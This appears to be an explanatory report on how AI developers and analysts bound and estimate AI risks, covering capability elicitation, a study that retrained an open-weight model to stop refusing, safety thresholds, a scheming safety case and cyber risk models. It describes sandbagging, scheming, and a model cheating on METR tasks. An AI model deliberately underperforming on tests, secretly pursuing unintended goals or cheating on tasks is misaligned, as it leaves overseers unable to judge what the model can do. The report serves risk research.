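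Suppose an AI incident affects at most 10,000 people, with a mean of 100, and costs each of them at most $5,000, with a mean of $50.

| What the analyst knows | Upper bound on the 95th percentile of total cost |
|---|---|
| The ranges only | $50 million |
| The ranges and means | $8 million |
| Also that at most 2.5% of incidents affect more than 500 people | $1 million |

In the second row, the means imply that at most 2.5% of incidents affect more than 4,000 people, and at most 2.5% cost each person more than $2,000. Multiplying those limits gives $8 million. Adding one fact about large incidents reduces that by a factor of eight, which suggests that studying how many people incidents reach could be more useful than estimating the mean more accurately.

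The bound can be higher than necessary. With those means, no combination of distributions could put the 95th percentile above $2 million. The method gives $8 million because a box drawn from a mean also contains some distributions with a different mean, as Ferson and colleagues acknowledge. The bound is still conservative if the means and ranges are correct.

An analyst often has to estimate those facts from a few observations. Ferson and colleagues show how to build a box directly from data, using standard confidence limits on the whole distribution. In their example with six observations, the 95% confidence limits allow about 52% of future values to be higher than the largest observed, so the upper bound on the 95th percentile is the assumed maximum. With fewer than roughly 740 observations, the data alone cannot lower that bound, and it depends entirely on how the maximum was chosen.

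### Limits set by physics, inventory or population

An analyst can sometimes find a maximum without any record of past harm. A can that holds 2 kg of uranium powder cannot release more than 2 kg. An AI agent with access to a $10,000 account cannot spend more than that from it. A disaster cannot kill more people than are alive.

Each limit applies only to the harm it describes, so the account balance does not limit what the agent could lose by signing a contract or deleting a customer's records. An inventory limit holds only while somebody enforces it. A population limit is certain, but it is usually too high to help anyone choose between safeguards. Developers can make these limits more useful by building them into the system's design, for example by giving the agent a smaller account.

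It can be hard to tell whether a stated maximum is a physical limit or only an estimate. Engineers who design large dams have long used the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and time. They estimate it by taking the largest recorded storms and increasing the rainfall to match the most moisture the air could plausibly hold. The result depends on which storms people happened to record and on how engineers adjust them, so a later storm could exceed it.

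In 2024 the US National Academies proposed to define the quantity by probability instead, as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year, in the climate of a stated period. This definition makes the remaining risk explicit. If the chosen chance were one in 10,000 a year, a dam that stood for 100 years would have about a 1% chance of receiving more than that depth of rain. Among 1,000 such dams in separate river basins, this would happen about once every ten years.

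The old definition gives an owner no way to judge how likely a larger storm is, although it sounds safer. Under the new one, engineers still have to extrapolate beyond their records to estimate a very rare event. They would also have to revise the depth as the climate changes.

### When the mean depends on the maximum

For some kinds of loss, an analyst needs a maximum loss even to calculate the mean loss. Suppose a disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than *x* is (1,000/*x*)^α. This is a power law, and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail.

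With α = 1, a disaster that exceeds a given size is a tenth as likely as one that exceeds a tenth of that size, but it is ten times as large. Disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people therefore add as much to the mean as those that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, or between 100,000 and a million. If losses have no maximum, there are infinitely many such ranges, so the mean is infinite. With α below 1, each range adds more than the one before. The mean is finite only if α is above 1 or losses have a maximum.

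The table gives the mean number of deaths for three exponents. In the last two columns, any disaster larger than the maximum counts as one of the maximum size.

| α | No maximum | Maximum of 80 million | Maximum of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | 12,300 | 16,900 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 565,000 | 5.7 million |

With α = 2, the maximum hardly affects the mean. With α = 0.5, raising the maximum a hundredfold makes the mean ten times as large. The median in that row is 4,000 deaths and the 95th percentile is 400,000. With the higher maximum, the mean is about 14 times the 95th percentile.

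Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found that the death tolls of historical pandemics have a tail so heavy that a curve fitted directly to the data has no finite mean. A pandemic's death toll cannot exceed the world's population, and they obtained a finite mean by building that limit into the analysis. That mean still depends heavily on disasters far worse than most of those on record.

Nobody knows whether losses from AI systems follow such a law. Farber (2012) notes in *Uncertainty* that heavy tails are common in systems with feedback between their parts, and that data rarely contain enough extreme events to show how quickly a tail thins out. Analysts can also find a heavy tail where there is none. One of Zhou's early estimates of ξ was 1.21, but any value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a toxicity score capped at 1. The corrected result is not evidence that AI harm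 has a light tail, because the score measures the wording of a reply rather than the damage that follows.

Farber also reports an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman that uncertainty about a thin tail can have much the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose an analyst has ten observations from a bell curve. If the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation, the chance that the next value is more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate both from the ten observations, the chance that it is more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about one in 2,000. Treating the estimates as exact would understate this chance by a factor of more than 1,000, even though the bell curve was the right choice.

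## How do AI developers bound what a model could do?

The methods in the last section bound how often a model does something harmful. Developers also need to know what it could do for a user who is determined to cause harm. A conservative bound on that hazard has to be an upper bound, but a test score is normally only a lower bound on capability. Solving a problem in a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the prompt, tool or extra training that would bring it out.

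OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. It called its evaluations a lower bound because different prompts, further training, longer runs or other scaffolding could get more out of the model. (Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, memory and extra attempts.)

Scores can be too low for ordinary reasons. While SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, was testing ChatGPT agent, the model apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. It scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, on the affected questions.

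Confidence intervals don't cover this kind of error. OpenAI calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and warns that they can be too narrow. If a model fails a problem in all 16 attempts, every resample also contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 17% on the success rate, and even that bound holds only if nobody finds a better prompt.

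A score can also be too high if the model finds the answers online, because it then gets credit for a skill it may not have. After OpenAI removed more of these leaks from a test on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, o3's score fell below the 43% the company had published earlier. So a score is a lower bound only if the model earned it with the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### Trying to reach the maximum

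Developers use capability elicitation to try to make a model show the most it can do. They often test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse requests. This resembles the unmitigated analysis of a nuclear accident, which also assumes no protection from safeguards that might fail.

Extra attempts also raise the score. OpenAI counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt would pass that test 72% of the time. This scoring method is appropriate for an attacker who can fail without being detected, but it exaggerates the danger from one who gets a single chance.

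If testers only have a version of a model that refuses some questions, they can make an assumption about how it would have answered them. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 50%, but if it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, it would have scored about 71% without refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026), which gives 80% in this example. The model could not have scored higher than that by answering every question, but it might have with better prompts or tools. For GPT-5.3-Codex the adjustment was small, since the model refused 8.3% of the questions on one biology test and under 4% on the others.

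### The 2025 study of open-weight models

Elicitation matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. After release, the developer cannot add safeguards or recall the model. Some developers estimated the harm from such releases by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is weak evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did the retraining itself before it released its gpt-oss models. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger model until it almost never refused unsafe requests. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible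 in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a terminal and a browser. OpenAI did not release the retrained versions.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large on many tests, partly because the refusals stopped | Small, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on three, and about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
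| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the most capable, mostly by small amounts | No comparison |
| Compared with human experts | Better on some tests, worse at troubleshooting protocols | No human baseline |

In cybersecurity, the researchers also tried other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. In emulated networks, the model never succeeded without hints. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and extra training in hacking did little to fix these problems.

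This "worst-case" result is closer to what Paté-Cornell calls a plausible upper bound (level 2) than to a true worst case, because it depends on what a believable attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have fallen short of the maximum: they had fairly little training data, their scaffolding was simple, and an attacker might gain something by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

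The comparison with other open-weight models was conservative because the researchers did not retrain those models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. The comparison with o3 is less reliable. OpenAI reasoned that the retrained model was generally weaker than o3, and that o3 was below "High", the level at which the company requires strong safeguards. A lower bound on o3's capabilities is enough for the first claim, but the second requires an upper bound, and o3's rating came from the kind of test that OpenAI calls a lower bound. A few weeks earlier, the company had described the models before ChatGPT agent as already "on the cusp" of High in biology.

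A developer can also misjudge risk by looking only at what each release adds. If ten releases are each three points better than the last, the tenth is 30 points better than the starting point, even though no single step was large. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### Safeguards for a threshold that "cannot be ruled out"

When a model is near a threshold, tests often cannot show whether it is above or below. Suppose the dangerous level is 70 on some scale, and a developer's best estimate for a model is 62, with a plausible range from 50 to 80. A developer who goes by the best estimate would not add safeguards. A developer who uses precautionary classification would add them, because the top of the range is above 70, and could leave them off only after showing that the model is safely below the threshold.

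Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using such weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that had reached the threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

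Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them in May 2025 while it was still evaluating the model. It did rule out the need for ASL-4 protections.

Anthropic had other reasons besides uncertainty. After releasing its previous top model, it had decided to protect the next one because it wanted to be ready and to practise before the protections became compulsory. It expected the new filters to block some harmless requests and to need a moderate amount of extra computing. It also said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, which would keep the precaution from becoming permanent by default.

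Two months later OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology. The threshold was a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and the company had no definitive evidence that this one could. The evidence it did have was mixed:

- The model scored below the median expert (42%) at troubleshooting published protocols.
- Seven outside experts gave it an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried.
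- The same experts found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that small gains add up. This addresses the problem of many small steps that Wallace and colleagues raised. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision in Fortune (2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should take.

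### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first gave a model a High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026. This rating means that a model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI found that past incidents that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests for each skill and rules out a High rating if a model fails any of the tests, but it does not treat passing all three as sufficient for that rating.

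GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough, though it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The benchmark has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the scores differ by about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considers other evidence, but scores this close are a good reason to start applying safeguards somewhat below a threshold.

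The tests can overstate or understate what a model could do. The emulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, so a pass may exaggerate what the model could do in practice. A failure rules out a High rating only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, so elicitation matters most when a model fails.

In March 2026, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the level above High. On 1 September, it rated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

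OpenAI replaced its "cannot rule out" judgement for Astra within 25 days, but in biology the judgement lasted longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it again gave a High rating without definitive evidence, and it was still treating new models as High in 2026. A developer could honestly say "cannot rule out" whether the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is 5% or 95%. Readers can tell which safeguards apply, but not how likely the danger is or which of two High models is more capable.

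### Two results that support different readings

A direct measurement can also produce a low best estimate and a worrying upper bound. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. For a typical single task, however, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

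The completion rates show no sign that AI helped, but so few people finished that the rates are weak evidence either way. For single tasks, where the estimate uses more of the data, the best estimate is a modest benefit that may not exist, and the upper bound is more than a doubling of the success rate. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the success rate. It is fair to say that the trial found "no significant difference", but it did not rule out a large effect.

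The upper figure of 2.62 applies only to those models and to people like the participants. Newer models may help more, and users who are better at getting answers out of a model may get more help from it. A developer in late 2026 therefore could not treat 2.62 as a conservative bound for its latest model.

The second result comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

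An employer who wants to know how much honest work to expect should use the lowest value. That value could be too low for a risk analyst, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. Treating cheating as success is a bounding assumption, much like counting refusals as correct answers, but it doesn't give a usable number here. METR had already warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher values mainly show that the real horizon could be beyond the test's range. The cheating is also a hazard in itself, however it is scored.

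### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to add a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists three kinds of uncertainty that the margin should cover:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
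- weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as poor elicitation
- safeguards that fail, for example because users get around them or switch them off.

The Code does not set a size for the margin. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, and the ability it measures doubles every four months. By the next test, the ability could be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as high. If better elicitation could also double the measured ability, the developer would have to act when that ability reached about a sixth of the dangerous level. Multiplying the two allowances may count the same improvement twice, because new scaffolding is one of the ways a model improves after an assessment. As with doses, a developer should check what each allowance covers before multiplying them.

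Google DeepMind builds in the first kind of allowance by setting alert thresholds so that, if a model stays below them, the company can assume that no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out a difficulty with this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Some of the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as awareness of its own situation, also make it more useful, so the developer is working to increase them.

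Many developers leave out the margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others treat it as a trigger for particular safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for all companies, so outsiders can compare their decisions.

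### What reviewers found missing in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind tried to establish an upper bound by argument. The company claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do that, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

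The safety case did not define "severe harm". In other work, Google DeepMind had described it as harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity, and had left it to society to decide what counts. The reviewers replied that a developer must at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Unless a developer states some such level, the claim that a model is not capable enough to cause severe harm has no definite meaning. Similarly, a nuclear analyst who calculated a dose would have nothing to compare it with if there were no 25 rem guideline.

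Engineers also demand much more evidence from a safety case when a failure could kill someone than when it would be a minor inconvenience. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, found no analysis of how much evidence it needed, so they made their own, based on how severe the harm could be, how widely people would be exposed to it and how easily they could control it. Google DeepMind had limited its claim to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or about 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers concluded that the required standard was high and that the evidence didn't meet it.

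Google DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own argument but did not estimate the remaining risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no concealment but crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million, is weaker because the loss was less than half their own threshold for severe harm.

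The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. The reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make one or had published it only as research. The reviewers had little contact with the company, and they praised it for setting out its argument openly enough for others to criticize.

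### How much can a failed test prove?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the tests, and a model with it fails with probability *q*, because the testers don't bring it out. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability after all is

0.5 × *q* / (0.5 × *q* + 0.5) = *q* / (*q* + 1)

If a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous ability, a test that finds nothing lowers that estimate by an amount that depends on how often the test misses the ability. Assuming the test never reports an ability the model lacks, the estimate falls to 9% if the test misses the ability 10% of the time, but only to 33% if it misses it half the time. More tests don't help if they would all miss the ability for the same reason.

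One possible reason is that the model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for not ruling it out. Training like that in the open-weight study partly addresses sandbagging, because rewarding a model for succeeding makes it harder for the model to hold back. But training can only reinforce successes that occur during it, so it would not work on a dangerous task that the model never properly tried.

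Even when a model cooperates, nobody knows how much more capability better elicitation would reveal. Testers often give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have. Developers can check whether extra effort still raises the score. In the open-weight study, extra effort hardly raised cybersecurity scores, which is some evidence that the researchers were close to the limit of their methods. It is weaker evidence about the limits of other people's methods, and Wallace and colleagues cite work in which more elaborate scaffolding improved results. Barrett and colleagues doubt that tests of a model's behaviour can ever be enough for a high-stakes decision. They also want evidence about how the developer works and supervises its models, as other high-hazard industries require.

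A more basic objection is that capability thresholds, like the capability scores Touzet and colleagues discuss, do not measure harm. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that in discussions of AI safety, severity is often inferred with little supporting data rather than observed. Converting a capability into an expected loss takes a separate risk model.

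A threshold can still be useful without such a model, just as the 25 rem guideline is useful without an exact dose. A developer can decide that a model that might help someone make a biological weapon requires strong safeguards without estimating how many people would die. But the developer cannot tell from the rating whether a further safeguard would be worth adding.

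## How do quantitative models estimate the severity of AI harms?

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm a capability is likely to cause. The modeller sets out a scenario of the steps between the capability and the harm, gives each step a probability or a quantity, and combines these values into an estimated loss. Touzet and colleagues consider both the scenarios and the numbers necessary, because scenarios help modellers avoid missing whole routes to harm and numbers help people choose between risks.

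When records don't contain the numbers they need, modellers ask experts to estimate them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this practice by noting that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts know how a plant works and can draw on decades of equipment failures.

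### SaferAI's nine models of cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of AI-assisted attacks, which they built mainly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Each model has four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

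Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That is 40 successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year. If AI increased the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to ten, the success rate to 6% and the cost per success to $600,000, annual damage would be $108 million. This is more than five times the original damage, even though no factor more than doubled.

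The modellers calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each of several steps. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They generally include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. With five such steps, each 60% likely to succeed, an attack would succeed 8% of the time. If AI raised the chance of success at each step to 70%, the attack would succeed 17% of the time.

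The modellers chose their scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that conduct espionage. The modellers included two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or too similar to others, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

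For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the factors without AI, using threat reports, case studies and expert review. To measure AI capability, they chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor for attackers whose AI could solve tasks up to a given level.

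Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. For each expert, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the expert's ranges and combined them into a total. Pooling all the experts' totals gives a distribution of annual damage, a level 4 result on Paté-Cornell's scale. The modellers use the mean of such a distribution as a central estimate of the overall risk. An upper percentile of the same distribution could serve as a bound.

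Studying that one scenario took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated more damage with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. They estimated significantly more damage still for an AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increases. Neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

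The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general, because the modellers had already excluded scenarios in which they expected AI not to help. Their comparisons between steps are more useful, since they could help a defender decide what to strengthen first.

The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other factors have no obvious ceiling. Severity, which is the damage per attack, was therefore among the hardest factors to estimate. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and the estimates for very capable AI are the least certain. This matters more now than in 2025 because OpenAI's High and Critical ratings in cybersecurity came after the study.

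The modellers assume that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Eight of the nine scenarios also rely on estimates from language models, which probably pushes the results down. In a comparison on the ransomware scenario, language models gave lower and less uncertain estimates of the extra damage than human experts did, and the gap grew for harder tasks. The results are presented as central estimates, but nobody knows whether they are too high or too low.

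The benchmarks are another weak point because neither tests social engineering, which means tricking people. So an expert has to guess how much better an AI's phishing emails would be if it could solve a certain cryptography puzzle.

### A hypothetical attack with three uncertain factors

A simpler model shows how much the result depends on how an analyst handles uncertainty. It estimates the cost of an AI-assisted attack by multiplying three independent, lognormal factors: the number of organisations reached, the number of systems harmed in each, and the cost per system.

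| Factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations reached | 100 | 266 | 1,000 |
| Systems harmed in each | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| Cost per system | $10,000 | $52,500 | $200,000 |

As with the doses, multiplying the medians gives the median loss and multiplying the means gives the mean loss, but multiplying the 95th percentiles gives far more than the 95th percentile of the loss.

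| What the analyst calculates | Loss | Attacks that would cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $10 million | 50% |
| Mean | $226 million | 11% |
| True 95th percentile | $610 million | 5% |
| Cost at its 95th percentile, means for the rest | $860 million | 3.7% |
| Cost and organisations at their 95th percentiles, mean for systems | $3.2 billion | 1.0% |
| All three at their 95th percentiles | $10 billion | 0.3% |

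An analyst could call either $10 million or $226 million a best estimate, and any of the last four figures conservative. All six figures come from the same inputs, but the highest is 1,000 times the lowest. A reader who sees only one of them needs to know how the analyst calculated it.

Only one input needs a bounding value here. Using bounding values for two, as is usual for the Safety Directors Forum, would give an estimate more than five times the true 95th percentile, mainly because the cost per system is so uncertain.

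The mean depends heavily on rare cases here too. The costliest 5% of attacks contribute about 80% of it, and the one attack in 350 that costs more than $10 billion contributes nearly 40%. If the analyst assumed that no attack could cost more than $10 billion, the mean would fall to about $165 million.

This calculation also assumes that the factors are independent, but a flaw in widely used software might let an attacker both reach more organisations and harm more systems in each. If the logarithms of every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the median would still be $10 million, but the 95th percentile would rise to about $2.9 billion and the mean to about $3.9 billion. SaferAI's models also treat their factors as independent. To add correlations, its modellers would have to ask the experts for even more numbers that are hard to judge.

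### Likelihood bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a method that does not need exact estimates. An assessor places each possible harm in a likelihood band and a severity band, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

Broad bands are useful when estimates are rough, because two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three may still choose the same band. But a harm with an 11% chance falls in the same top band as one with a 90% chance, while a harm with a 9% chance falls in the band below. The final level has no unit, such as dollars or deaths, so assessors cannot compare it with the price of a safeguard.

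The result is a central estimate if the assessor chooses the band that seems most likely. It is a bound only if the assessor deliberately chooses a higher band or uses the top of each band. An assessor who did that at every step of a long scenario would face the compounding problem again.

The bands come with everyday examples to help people judge small probabilities, but some examples are in the wrong band. The band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 includes tossing seven heads in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 128. The band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 includes throwing a double six three times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on the dice example could choose a band two levels too high. The project's overview, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, acknowledges that examples might anchor an assessor's thinking. It also lists subjective probabilities,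 unforeseen risks and the work involved as weaknesses of the method.

The method's advantage is that it makes the search for harms systematic. The assessor goes through a list of AI capabilities, fields of dangerous knowledge and parts of society that AI could affect, and looks for possible harms under each. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only one kind of risk, but in much more detail.

### The MIT survey of 272 experts

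A survey can cover even more risks by asking experts directly for the final probability instead of estimating each step. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

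Experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity. The estimates in the last column are for a scenario in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

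| Risk | Current practices continue | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

If current practices continued, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With precautions, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

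These figures are central estimates of the panel's beliefs. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, so the upper end is not a conservative bound on the real probability. If the whole field were too pessimistic or too optimistic, a larger panel would narrow the interval around the wrong value. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

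The average severity scores are less informative than the probabilities. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition all scored 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. Averaging gives the step from 4 to 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2, although the first could mean hundreds of thousands more deaths.

The definition of "catastrophic" also makes the probabilities hard to interpret. Either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage counts as catastrophic, which values a death at $100,000. Readers may picture mass death when the probability mostly reflects financial loss. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If the cost were $300 billion a year, AI would only have to raise it by 7% to add $100 billion over five years. Experts who counted such a gradual increase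 as a catastrophe would give a much higher probability than those who pictured one enormous attack.

This may partly explain why forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. At least one of them set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that bias may have inflated their experts' answers, but report that the average answers are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

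Readers cannot add the probabilities of the individual risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that chance depends on how often the risks occur together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 85% if they were independent but 10% if they always happened together. The survey did not collect estimates of the combined probability, and the risks probably overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

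MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, lists ten areas of harm that the experts had to consider, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. This breadth is the survey's main advantage over SaferAI's models, which count only economic damage. But two experts who give the same probability may have different harms in mind, and readers cannot trace that probability to a step they could check.

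### How the choice of average changes a headline

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* estimates the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes a catastrophe, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that estimated the chance at 15%. The essay uses a model by Joe Carlsmith (2021) in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe ones, and an unsafe system must gain enough power to overcome humanity.

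Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps, given the steps before it. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The headline result, a geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

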